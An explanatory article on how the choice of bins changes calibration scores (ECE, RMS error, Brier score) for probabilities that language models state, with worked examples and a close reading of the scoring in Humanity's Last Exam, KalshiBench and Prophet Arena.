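# How the choice of bins affects calibration scores for probabilities stated by language models

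## Stated probabilities, calibration error and bins

Language models can state the probability that their answers are right. If a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and for the probability that its answer is right, it may write "Canberra" and "0.95". The 0.95 is a stated probability, which research papers often call verbalised confidence. Users can take such numbers at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. To measure calibration, evaluators usually sort the stated probabilities into groups, called bins, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. The score therefore depends on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries as well as on the model.

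### Asking for a number

Researchers ask the model for a probability in an ordinary sentence in the prompt. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, coined the term "verbalized probability" and trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence such as "61%". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got probabilities from chat models without special training. They asked for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)", and gave a template for the reply so that a program could extract the number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked for a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty") and divided it by 100.

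Calibration error also depends on how the prompt asks for a probability. Tian and colleagues compared asking for the answer and probability together with asking for the answer first and the probability in a second turn. For GPT-3.5 on 1,000 trivia questions, the calibration error (lower is better) was 0.068 when both were requested together and 0.131 when they were requested in separate turns. When the single prompt asked for two guesses, each with its own probability, the error fell to 0.050. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also tests asking for confidence in a separate chat session, on the theory that errors are easier to spot in someone else's answer. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same prompt for both, as well as the same bins.

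### Why not read the probabilities inside the model?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Evaluators can turn these probabilities into a confidence score, and *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes two common methods. Evaluators can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True". In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to sum to one.

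Evaluators often cannot get a model's token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues gave this as a main reason for asking the model instead, since the companies behind closed models may return only text. The restriction also affects newer models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error message that the company's interface returns for most of the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities.) In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer reported getting logprobs from those two models with reasoning switched off.

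Even where a model's token probabilities are available, they may not measure its confidence in a claim. Lin and colleagues pointed out that these probabilities describe uncertainty about wording, so a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing, even when the model is sure of the claim. A false sentence can also have a high probability because each word follows naturally from the ones before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong and colleagues.

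Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning has often nearly settled the answer before the model writes it, so the token probabilities cluster near 0 or 1. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) calls this saturation. Using the first token of the reply instead does not help, because its probability is not that of the answer the model eventually reaches (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026). Researchers disagree, too, on what a token-based score is. The definitions that *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects from earlier papers include the probability of the answer string, the share of ten sampled replies that give the answer, and an average over every token in the reasoning.

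The evidence on whether stated probabilities are better calibrated is mixed. Tian and colleagues found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated probabilities often had half the calibration error of the models' own answer probabilities, which they had to estimate from repeated samples. They suspected that training on human feedback had worsened the calibration of the answer probabilities, and confirmed in Llama-2-70B that such training generally does so. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, found that methods with access to the model's internals were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. More recently, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 hard factual questions and found both kinds of score badly calibrated, with errors of at least 0.70 out of a possible 1. The better argument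 for stated probabilities is that they are easy to obtain. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a single reply from a closed model is enough.

### What the number is a probability of

In a test of factual questions, the stated probability is scored against whether the model's answer is correct. A grader, often another language model, marks each answer right or wrong. Tian and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether a reply meant the same as the reference answer. In a forecasting test, the probability is scored against whether the event happens.

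The formulas below apply both to event forecasts and to the probabilities models give for their own answers, but the two kinds of data differ. Forecasters who take the same questions are scored against the same outcomes. Models that answer the same factual questions are each scored on their own answers, so a model that answers more questions correctly has more 1s among its outcomes. A model that offers its best guess will also usually give it a probability above 50%, and Xiong and colleagues saw mostly values between 80% and 100%. An event forecast can fall anywhere on the scale, and a forecast of 5% expresses as much confidence as one of 95%.

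The event that a stated probability refers to can also depend on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes between probabilities given before and after the model reasons. The first concerns whether the model can solve the question, and the second concerns whether the particular answer it reached is correct.

### Why calibration needs groups

Write $p$ for the stated probability and $z$ for the outcome, coded 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it states,

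$$P(z = 1 \mid p) = p.$$

A single case cannot show whether a stated probability is well calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a prediction of 0.7, which misses by 0.3 if the claim is true and by 0.7 if it is false. Ten predictions of 0.7 match the observed frequency exactly if seven of the ten claims are true. But ten cases are still few. If the true frequency is 0.7, the observed frequency in ten cases has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so six or eight true claims would not be unusual. With 200 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03.

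The image and text classifiers that dominated earlier research on calibration produce probabilities that vary continuously, so two predictions almost never share the same number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave this as the reason for pooling neighbouring predictions into bins. Two types of bins are common. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, such as ten intervals of 0.1. Equal-mass bins (also called quantile or adaptive bins) each hold about the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse.

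Stated probabilities allow a third method, distinct-value grouping, because models repeat the same numbers. Dai and Wang counted only 15 to 28 different values per model on the scale from 0 to 100. The evaluator can therefore make one group for each number the model stated, without choosing bin edges. This is also a natural way to check human forecasters. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains calibration by grouping all forecasts of 0.8 and checking whether four in five of the events occurred. The drawback is that a number the model states only twice forms a group of two, and the observed frequency in such a small group provides very little information about calibration.

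A reliability diagram plots each group of predictions as a point, with its mean stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane advises against plotting points at the middle of each bin, as some papers do, because the predictions in a bin may fall mostly to one side of the middle. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents.

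### From the diagram to a score

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For $N$ predictions in $B$ bins, with $n_b$ predictions in bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar z_b - \bar p_b\bigr|,$$

where $\bar p_b$ is the mean stated probability in the bin and $\bar z_b$ the observed frequency. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by bin size. In 2015 Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, used it with ten bins to score predictions of a yes-or-no outcome. Guo and colleagues applied it two years later to the event "the prediction is correct", with equal-width bins, and most work on language models follows their version.

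Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a small case: nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, which a classifier labels with probabilities between 0.51 and 0.92, six of them correctly. With five equal-width bins, three bins are occupied:

| Bin | Predictions | Mean probability | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.062 |
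| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. With ten equal-width bins instead of five, the same nine predictions have an ECE of 0.176, largely because one wrong answer given a probability of 0.92 is now alone in its bin and adds 0.10.

The RMS calibration error (root mean square) squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

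$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\bar z_b - \bar p_b\bigr)^2}.$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. For example, two bins with the same number of predictions and gaps of 0.02 and 0.14 have an ECE of 0.08 and an RMS error of 0.10. On the same bins, RMS error is always at least as large as ECE, so one paper's ECE is not directly comparable with another's RMS error. Papers also use the names inconsistently. Tian and colleagues describe their "ECE" as an average of squared errors, while the "mean absolute deviation" in Lin and colleagues is an ECE with equal-mass bins.

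A model can have a low value of either score even when its stated probabilities are not very useful. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and states 0.70 every time has an ECE of zero, but these probabilities don't help a reader decide which answers to trust. Matta and colleagues use this constant predictor to argue that calibration alone is not enough. They add that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions, so a model can be well calibrated on a whole benchmark but poorly calibrated on one topic within it.

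The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - z_i)^2,$$

so each answer contributes on its own: a correct answer stated at 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, and a correct answer stated at 0.9 adds 0.01. What the score measures is broader than calibration. Lin and colleagues describe it as calibration error combined with sharpness, meaning roughly how far the probabilities move towards 0 and 1. The constant predictor above, with its perfect ECE, has a Brier score of 0.21.

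### Two invented models

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 400 factual questions. Each states a probability of 0.90 for 200 of its answers and 0.95 for the other 200.

| Model | Stated probability | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| A | 0.95 | 200 | 174 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.90 | 200 | 172 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.95 | 200 | 182 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

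Grouping by distinct value gives two groups for each model, each with half the weight. The ECE of A is $0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.08$. The ECE of B is 0.04, half of A's, so B is better calibrated by this score.

The errors differ in direction as well as in size. B is overconfident at both values. A is underconfident at 0.90 and overconfident at 0.95, and it is wrong more often on the answers it gives 0.95. Grouping answers by distinct value keeps A's two errors separate, but a bin that contains both values lets the errors offset each other and changes which model appears better calibrated.

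## Binning rules in tests of factual answers

Evaluators who score factual answers mostly use either equal-mass bins, usually of 100 answers or fewer, or equal-width bins, usually 10, 15 or 20 of them. The best-known score based on equal-mass bins comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and several later benchmarks reuse its code.

### How Humanity's Last Exam computes its score

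*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. The organisers tried each question on several leading models before human experts reviewed it, and rejected it if the models could answer it. This filter partly explains the models' low accuracy. It also explains some of their overconfidence, because it removes questions on which a confident model was right and keeps those on which it was wrong.

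The prompt calls for an explanation, an answer and then "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". The format follows SimpleQA, an earlier test of short factual questions. Because the confidence score comes last, it is a probability for the answer the model has just given.

A second model, o3-mini, acts as judge. It extracts the final answer from the response, checks whether it matches the reference, and copies out the stated probability. The UK government's library of AI evaluations includes a version of the test, and the page documenting that version, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the judge's instructions, which include "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available." A response that breaks off early therefore counts as a wrong answer given with complete certainty. If this happens on 200 of the 2,500 questions and the tested model is perfectly calibrated on the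 rest, the 200 responses fill two bins, each with a gap of 1, and the RMS error is $\sqrt{0.08} = 0.28$.

The scoring program then sorts the answers by stated probability and cuts the sorted list into bins of 100, so 2,500 answers make 25 bins. It computes the RMS error from these bins. The benchmark's publishers multiply the result by 100, so an error of 0.28 appears as 28.

The bin size of 100 is a default setting. Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* refers only to the "default hyperparameters" of code from a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which corrected many of the benchmark's questions and followed its official code, gives the values as $p = 2$, which means the gaps are squared, and $\beta = 100$. It calls $\beta$ a smoothing parameter, but $\beta$ is the target number of answers per bin.

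The bin size of 100 comes from earlier work on classifiers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) has "approximately 100 samples in each bin", and *AugMix* (2019) uses bins of 100 with the same RMS formula. Guo and colleagues instead used 15 equal-width bins. A fixed size keeps the observed frequencies reasonably stable. With 100 answers in a bin, the frequency varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points. An equal-width bin may hold only three answers, so its frequency can vary much more.

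### Ties, leftovers and the last bin

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, print a complete version of the routine with a bin size of 50. It sorts the answers with NumPy's `argsort` and has no rule for ties. By default, `argsort` does not guarantee the order of equal values. If 600 answers all have a stated probability of 95%, the routine arbitrarily determines which of them share a bin, and the score can change with the order of the data file.

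When the number of answers is not a multiple of 50, the remaining answers go into the last bin. For example, 2,030 answers would make 39 bins of 50 and a last bin of 80. The sum includes every bin. The listing also discards answers without a stated probability, whereas the judge in Humanity's Last Exam would enter 100 for them.

The original routine probably differs from this listing in another way, because it seems to leave out the last bin. The evidence comes from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark. It gives the average stated probability and the scores of four OpenAI models, along with the score each model would have had if random numbers had replaced its stated probabilities. All figures are percentages.

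| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated probability | Difference | Published RMS error | RMS error with random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85.0 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (high), text-only questions | 13.4 | 96 | 82.6 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1 | 77 | 58.9 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 (high) | 20.3 | 55 | 34.7 | 34 | 36 |

If every answer counts, no choice of bins can make the RMS error smaller than the difference between mean stated probability and accuracy:

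$$\mathrm{RMS} \;\ge\; \mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\bar z - \bar p\bigr|,$$

where $\bar z$ is the accuracy and $\bar p$ the mean stated probability over all answers. Merging bins can make positive and negative gaps cancel, and putting all the answers in one bin cancels as much as possible, which leaves exactly this difference. Yet all four published errors are smaller than the difference. Rounding could explain the shortfall for o3, but it is too large for rounding in the other three.

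A loop that stops one bin early would produce such numbers. If o1's gap were 85 points in every bin, leaving out one of the 25 bins would multiply the RMS error by $\sqrt{24/25}$ and give 83.3, compared with the published 83. For o3-mini, there are about 2,150 text-only questions, so the last bin would hold about 150 answers. The same calculation then gives 79.7, compared with the published 80.

The results for random numbers support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, paired with answers of accuracy $a$, should have an RMS error of about $\sqrt{1/12 + (0.5 - a)^2}$. For o3 this is 0.41, or 0.38 without the top bin. Han and colleagues published 0.36, so a missing bin explains only part of the difference from 0.41.

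If the last bin is missing, the published scores leave out the 100 or so answers in which each model was most confident. For the overconfident models in the table, this lowers the error by roughly two or three points, which is small compared with an error of 80. In the example of the 200 broken-off responses, it would lower the error from 28 to 20. The effect is larger on a smaller test. Models A and B each have 400 answers, so leaving out the last bin of 100 would discard a quarter of the data. If the answers in each bin were correct as often as all answers with the same stated probability, A's RMS error would fall from 0.08 to about 0.07.

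### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 paper, Phan and colleagues reported very high calibration errors, from 73 for DeepSeek-R1 to 89 for GPT-4o, with accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4%. A few months later, o3 had an error of 34 and looked much better calibrated than its predecessors.

Han and colleagues compared the models' calibration errors with the error from random numbers, and o1, o3-mini and o4-mini all did clearly worse. The error of o3 was 34, against 36 for random numbers, a difference they did not consider significant. Its stated probabilities were spread almost evenly over the scale and were not strongly related to its accuracy. On a test where models are usually wrong, a model can reduce its error just by stating lower probabilities, even if they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

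Random numbers are also an easy baseline to beat. If o3 had stated 20% for every answer, its RMS error would have been about 4 percentage points, nearly all of it from chance variation in bins of 100 answers.

The same model, o3, was instead underconfident on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematical word problems. It answered 96.7% of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 84%. Its calibration error was 24, while the other three models had errors of 3 or 4. When Han and colleagues changed the prompt to also ask for an explanation of the confidence score, o3's error fell to 9 with the same bin size.

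More recent models have lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, but most are still far from calibrated. Among the models Zhai and colleagues tested on the text-only questions in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 40, with an accuracy of 39%. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more accurate, at 40%, but had an error of 56. Grok 4.1 had the highest error, 73. Faulty questions and answer keys account for part of these errors. On the corrected version of the benchmark, the errors of the seven models with published results were 7 to 10 points lower, a larger change than the missing bin would cause.

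On the current Scale Labs leaderboard, the most accurate model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. The next two models are almost equal in accuracy, at 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The error of 51 probably depends little on the choice of bins, because a model this overconfident has an average confidence above its accuracy in nearly every bin. The choice of bins could matter more for the error of 20.

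### Smaller tests with smaller bins

Evaluators with fewer questions have used the same routine with smaller bins. Lee and Chowdhary had 2,000 true statements, which make 40 bins of 50. They presented each statement to the model three times, with the user claiming it was correct, claiming it was incorrect, and giving no opinion. For every model, the RMS error was lowest when the user was right and highest when the user was wrong. The difference was about 15 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 68 for o3-mini. Since the bin size was 50 throughout, differences of this size come from the models' answers.

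*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has only 398 problems, each of which asks the model to prove a theorem from a recent computer science paper. The model states a probability while writing its proof, and the outcome is 1 if at least two of three AI judges accept the proof. The scoring works as it does for factual questions, although these are not factual questions in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues used the released code from Humanity's Last Exam with $\beta = 40$. The default of 100 would have given them three bins.

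A bin size of 40 gives nine bins, and if the leftover proofs join the last bin, it holds 78. If the released code omits that bin, the score would leave out a fifth of the proofs, the ones the models were most confident about. An omission that shifts the score by a couple of points on Humanity's Last Exam could change the results on these proofs considerably.

The RMS errors ranged from 1.7 to 19.1, and the ranking by calibration differed from the ranking by accepted proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort had the highest share of proofs accepted, 18.1%, and an error of 10.8. At the next lower effort, it had 15.6% accepted and an error of 4.3. The three versions of Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest errors, between 1.7 and 2.5, but only about 2% of their proofs were accepted. Yang and colleagues warn that a predictor that always stated a probability near 2% could do as well.

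The small bins also make the scores noisy. Suppose such a predictor states 2% every time and each proof has a 2% chance of acceptance. In bins of 40, chance alone produces an RMS error of about $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 40} = 0.022$, or 2.2 on the scale of the published scores. The errors of the three Opus versions are all close to this value, so their order is weak evidence of which is best calibrated.

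### Equal-width bins

Some standard software uses equal-width bins by default. The *Calibration Error* function in TorchMetrics, a library of scoring tools, uses 15 equal-width bins and absolute gaps unless the user changes the settings. A researcher who keeps these defaults therefore gets an ECE with 15 bins, the same number that Guo and colleagues used.

Both kinds of bins can appear in the same analysis. Han and colleagues calculated their scores with the routine from Humanity's Last Exam but drew their calibration curves with ten equal-width bins. Readers cannot calculate the score from the points on the curve, because the points represent different groups of answers from those used in the score. For GSM8K, they also left bins with fewer than 30 responses off the graph.

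In July 2026, Matta and colleagues wrote that the RMS error of Humanity's Last Exam uses 20 equal-width bins. But under the code settings that Zhai and colleagues report, 2,500 answers make 25 equal-mass bins of 100 answers each. If a model states a probability of at least 90% for 2,000 of those answers, the equal-width rule puts the 2,000 into two bins, while the equal-mass rule spreads them over 20.

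The mistake does not invalidate the errors Matta and colleagues measured, since they used 20 equal-width bins in their own experiment. But their numbers are not on the same scale as the leaderboard's, even though both are called RMS calibration error. Matta and colleagues also excluded responses in which the model declined to answer or ran out of tokens, while on Humanity's Last Exam a response that stops before stating a number counts as 100% confident.

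Evaluators who run each question more than once must also decide what counts as a prediction. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question and scored each one separately. Since December 2025, the UK government's version of *Humanity's Last Exam* has instead combined the stated probabilities from repeated runs before calculating the error. If it averages them, stated probabilities of 80% and 95% are scored as a single prediction of 87.5%.

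| Evaluation | Size | Bins | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues) | 2,500 questions | Equal-mass, 100 answers each | Squared (RMS) |
| HLE-Verified (Zhai and colleagues) | Text-only questions, five runs each | Equal-mass, 100 answers each | Squared (RMS) |
| AssertBench (Lee and Chowdhary) | 2,000 statements, three prompts each | Equal-mass, 50 answers each | Squared (RMS) |
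| TCSAlgBench (Yang and colleagues) | 398 theorems | Equal-mass, 40 answers each | Squared (RMS) |
| SimpleQA sample (Matta and colleagues) | 1,500 questions, 16 runs each | 20 equal-width | Squared (RMS) |
| Software default (TorchMetrics) | Any | 15 equal-width | Absolute (ECE) |

Every rule in the table puts the two probabilities that models A and B state, 0.90 and 0.95, in separate bins. The 200 answers at each value divide evenly into bins of 100, 50 or 40, and bins a fifteenth or a twentieth of the scale wide are narrow enough to separate the values. Ten equal-width bins may not separate them, because if the top bin includes answers at exactly 0.90, it holds all 400 answers from each model, and A's errors at the two values offset each other.

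## Binning rules in tests of forecasts

Recent tests of forecasts commonly use ten equal-width bins, which may put the 0.90 and 0.95 stated by models A and B in the same bin. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) uses such bins to test predictions of the words companies will use in earnings calls. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also uses them and puts each boundary value in the lower bin, so its bins are [0, 0.1], (0.1, 0.2] and so on. Under that rule, 0.90 falls in the ninth bin and 0.95 in the tenth, so A's two errors stay separate.

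Event forecasts can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and extreme ones are common. For example, a question about which team will win a championship is split into one yes-or-no question per team. All but one of these resolve to "no", so a sensible forecaster states many probabilities near zero. Ten equal-width bins would put forecasts of 1% and 9% in the same bin, although one is nine times the other.

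Samples are often small because evaluators need events that happened after the models' training data ends. Many questions also depend on the same event, so a test may contain less information than the same number of independent questions would.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Nel sampled 300 yes-or-no questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. The questions cover 13 categories and 46 days, and 121 of them resolved to "yes". To limit repetition, Nel kept at most two questions from any recurring series.

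Each model answered "yes" or "no" and then gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". Nel sorted these numbers into ten bins of width 0.1. The first two columns of the table give the resulting scores, and the last two compare the models' answers with their stated confidence.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | "Yes" answers | Numbers in the upper five bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
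| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | 0.297 | 72 | 180 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.433 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 |

The models rank in the same order on both scores. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of the overall "yes" rate, which has a Brier score of 0.241. The three models in the middle are too close to rank. With 300 questions, a bin holds 30 forecasts on average, and the observed frequency in a bin of 30 can have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Some bins were much smaller, such as DeepSeek's bin from 0.2 to 0.3, which held four forecasts. Small bins also raise the measured ECE above the true one, an effect known as sampling bias.

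A larger problem appears in the last two columns. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions, yet only one of the 300 numbers it gave was below 50%. It had apparently given its confidence in its answer instead of the probability of "yes".

### "Yes" or the likelier side

An evaluator can compare the forecast probability of "yes", $p$, with whether the event happened, or first fold the forecast into confidence in the more likely answer. Folding replaces $p$ with $\max(p, 1-p)$. For example, a 20% probability of "yes" becomes 80% confidence in "no", and the outcome is 1 if the event did not happen. Folded forecasts resemble the probabilities in a factual test, which run from 50% to 100% if the model can only answer yes or no.

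Folding can change the ECE a great deal. Suppose a model forecasts 200 events and leans towards "yes":

| Probability of "yes" | Forecasts | Events that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.10 before folding. After folding, all 200 forecasts have a confidence of 0.80. The model was right on 90 of the first hundred and 70 of the second, which is 80% of the 200, so the folded ECE is zero.

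The two errors cancel because folding reverses the sign of the gap for forecasts below 50%. If 30 of the first hundred events had happened instead of 10, the model would have been overconfident on both sides, and the ECE would be 0.10 before and after folding. The ECE after folding therefore still reflects overconfidence but can miss a bias towards "yes" or "no". If the bins are symmetric around 0.5, folding merges each bin with its mirror image, so it can lower the ECE but never raise it. For Claude Opus 4.5 on KalshiBench, merging the mirror-image bins lowers the ECE from 0.120 to about 0.095.

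A forecast of exactly 50% has no likelier side, so the evaluator needs a rule for ties. The Brier score does not require this rule because $(p - z)^2 = ((1-p) - (1-z))^2$, so the score is the same whichever side the evaluator picks.

Nel used both conventions. The ECE and the reliability diagrams use the probability of "yes", while the average confidence reported for each model is folded. In the top bin of GPT-5.2's diagram, 33.7% of the events happened, a figure listed under "accuracy". By Nel's separate count of wrong answers, about 72% of the model's answers with confidence above 90% were right.

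If GPT-5.2 was reporting confidence in its answers, its average confidence of 80.1% should be compared with its accuracy of 65.3%. The difference of 14.8 percentage points implies an ECE of at least 0.148, a lower bound far below the published 0.395. Different bins would not have exposed the problem, because the gaps in all of GPT-5.2's occupied bins are in the same direction, so a single bin holding every forecast would also give 0.395.

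The other models seem to have mixed the two readings to varying degrees. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave 257 numbers in the upper half of the scale but answered "yes" only 96 times. Folded confidence is a safer basis for comparison, since "no, 10%" and "no, 90%" both fold to 90%. Qwen3-235B was the most overconfident model, with folded confidence 16.0 points above its accuracy, and GPT-5.2 came second. Much of GPT-5.2's calibration score probably reflects how the model read the prompt, though Nel concluded from it that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

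*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) has the same ambiguity. Karkar and Chopra asked four models for "YES" or "NO" and a confidence between 0 and 1, and scored the number as the probability of "yes". Their examples include a "NO" with a confidence of 0.34, which looks like a probability of "yes", and a "NO" with 0.85, which looks like confidence in the answer.

In their results, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. Both figures can't be right if the numbers it gave were probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, above 50% for "yes" and below 50% for "no". A correct answer would then have a squared error of at most 0.25, and a wrong answer at most 1, so the highest possible Brier score would be $0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$.

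Karkar and Chopra also do not state how many bins they used. Each of their ECE values comes from 25 questions, so ten equally filled bins would hold only two or three questions each. Readers cannot reproduce the values or judge how much they depend on the binning.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), is much larger. Yang and colleagues collected 1,367 events from Kalshi that resolved before 11 October 2025. Each event, such as "Who will win the championship?", contains one or more yes-or-no questions, which they call markets, for a total of 72,136. All models received the same news and market prices and stated a probability of "yes" for each market. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolved, because those depend mainly on access to the latest news.

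The paper computes the ECE with ten bins, and its reliability diagrams show bins of width 0.1. The table gives results for the five models the paper highlights and for the market price treated as a forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Place among the models | ECE | Place among the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | 0.042 | 2 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 2 | 0.043 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | 0.041 | 1 |
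| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | 0.067 | 5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 5 | 0.060 | 4 |
| Market price | 0.187 | – | 0.069 | – |

The rankings by ECE and Brier score differ, unlike on KalshiBench. In the full results for 23 models and variants, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest ECE, 0.030, but several forecasters had better Brier scores. DeepSeek-R1 was last on both, with an ECE of 0.165 and a Brier score of 0.303. The market price ranked third on Brier score and nineteenth of 24 on ECE.

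Some of these differences are very small. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok-4 have ECEs within 0.002 of one another. Yang and colleagues give confidence intervals for the Brier scores, roughly ±0.005 to ±0.008 for these models, but not for ECE.

The two scores also weight the questions differently. For the Brier score, Yang and colleagues average the markets within each event and then average the events, so every event counts equally. For ECE, they pool all markets, so an event with 50 candidates counts 50 times as much as an event with a single question. Models may rank differently on the two scores both because of this weighting and because calibration is only one part of the Brier score.

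A smaller run shows how much ECE can depend on the sample. On 100 events drawn at random from the full set, Grok-4's ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.117, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.067 to 0.036, moving it from last of the five models to second. The wording of the prompt mattered less. With three alternative wordings, Grok-4's ECE on the same 100 events was between 0.102 and 0.124.

In the same run, Yang and colleagues asked each model for the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" and averaged the two estimates, which lowered the ECE of four of the five models. They took this as evidence that models are biased towards "yes", an error that folding can hide.

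### Questions that resolve together

The 72,136 markets in Prophet Arena are far from independent. If one team wins a championship, all the others lose. Questions about whether the price of bitcoin will exceed $200,000 and $220,000 are also linked, since any price above $220,000 is also above $200,000.

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.90. If the events are independent, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.03. If they instead form ten independent groups of ten, and every event in a group has the same outcome, the standard deviation is about 0.095. A gap of ten percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency would be strong evidence of miscalibration in the first case but unremarkable in the second. More bins or different edges cannot fix this, because the second case has only ten independent outcomes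 however the forecasts are binned.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of calibration in prediction markets, calculates standard errors that account for contracts on the same event resolving together. For its estimates of how market prices relate to outcomes, these were roughly 50 times as large as standard errors that ignore this dependence. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, ignoring the dependence was like assuming about 2,500 times as much data.

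Even without this problem, detecting small differences in score takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier-score advantage of 0.02 over the market price. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

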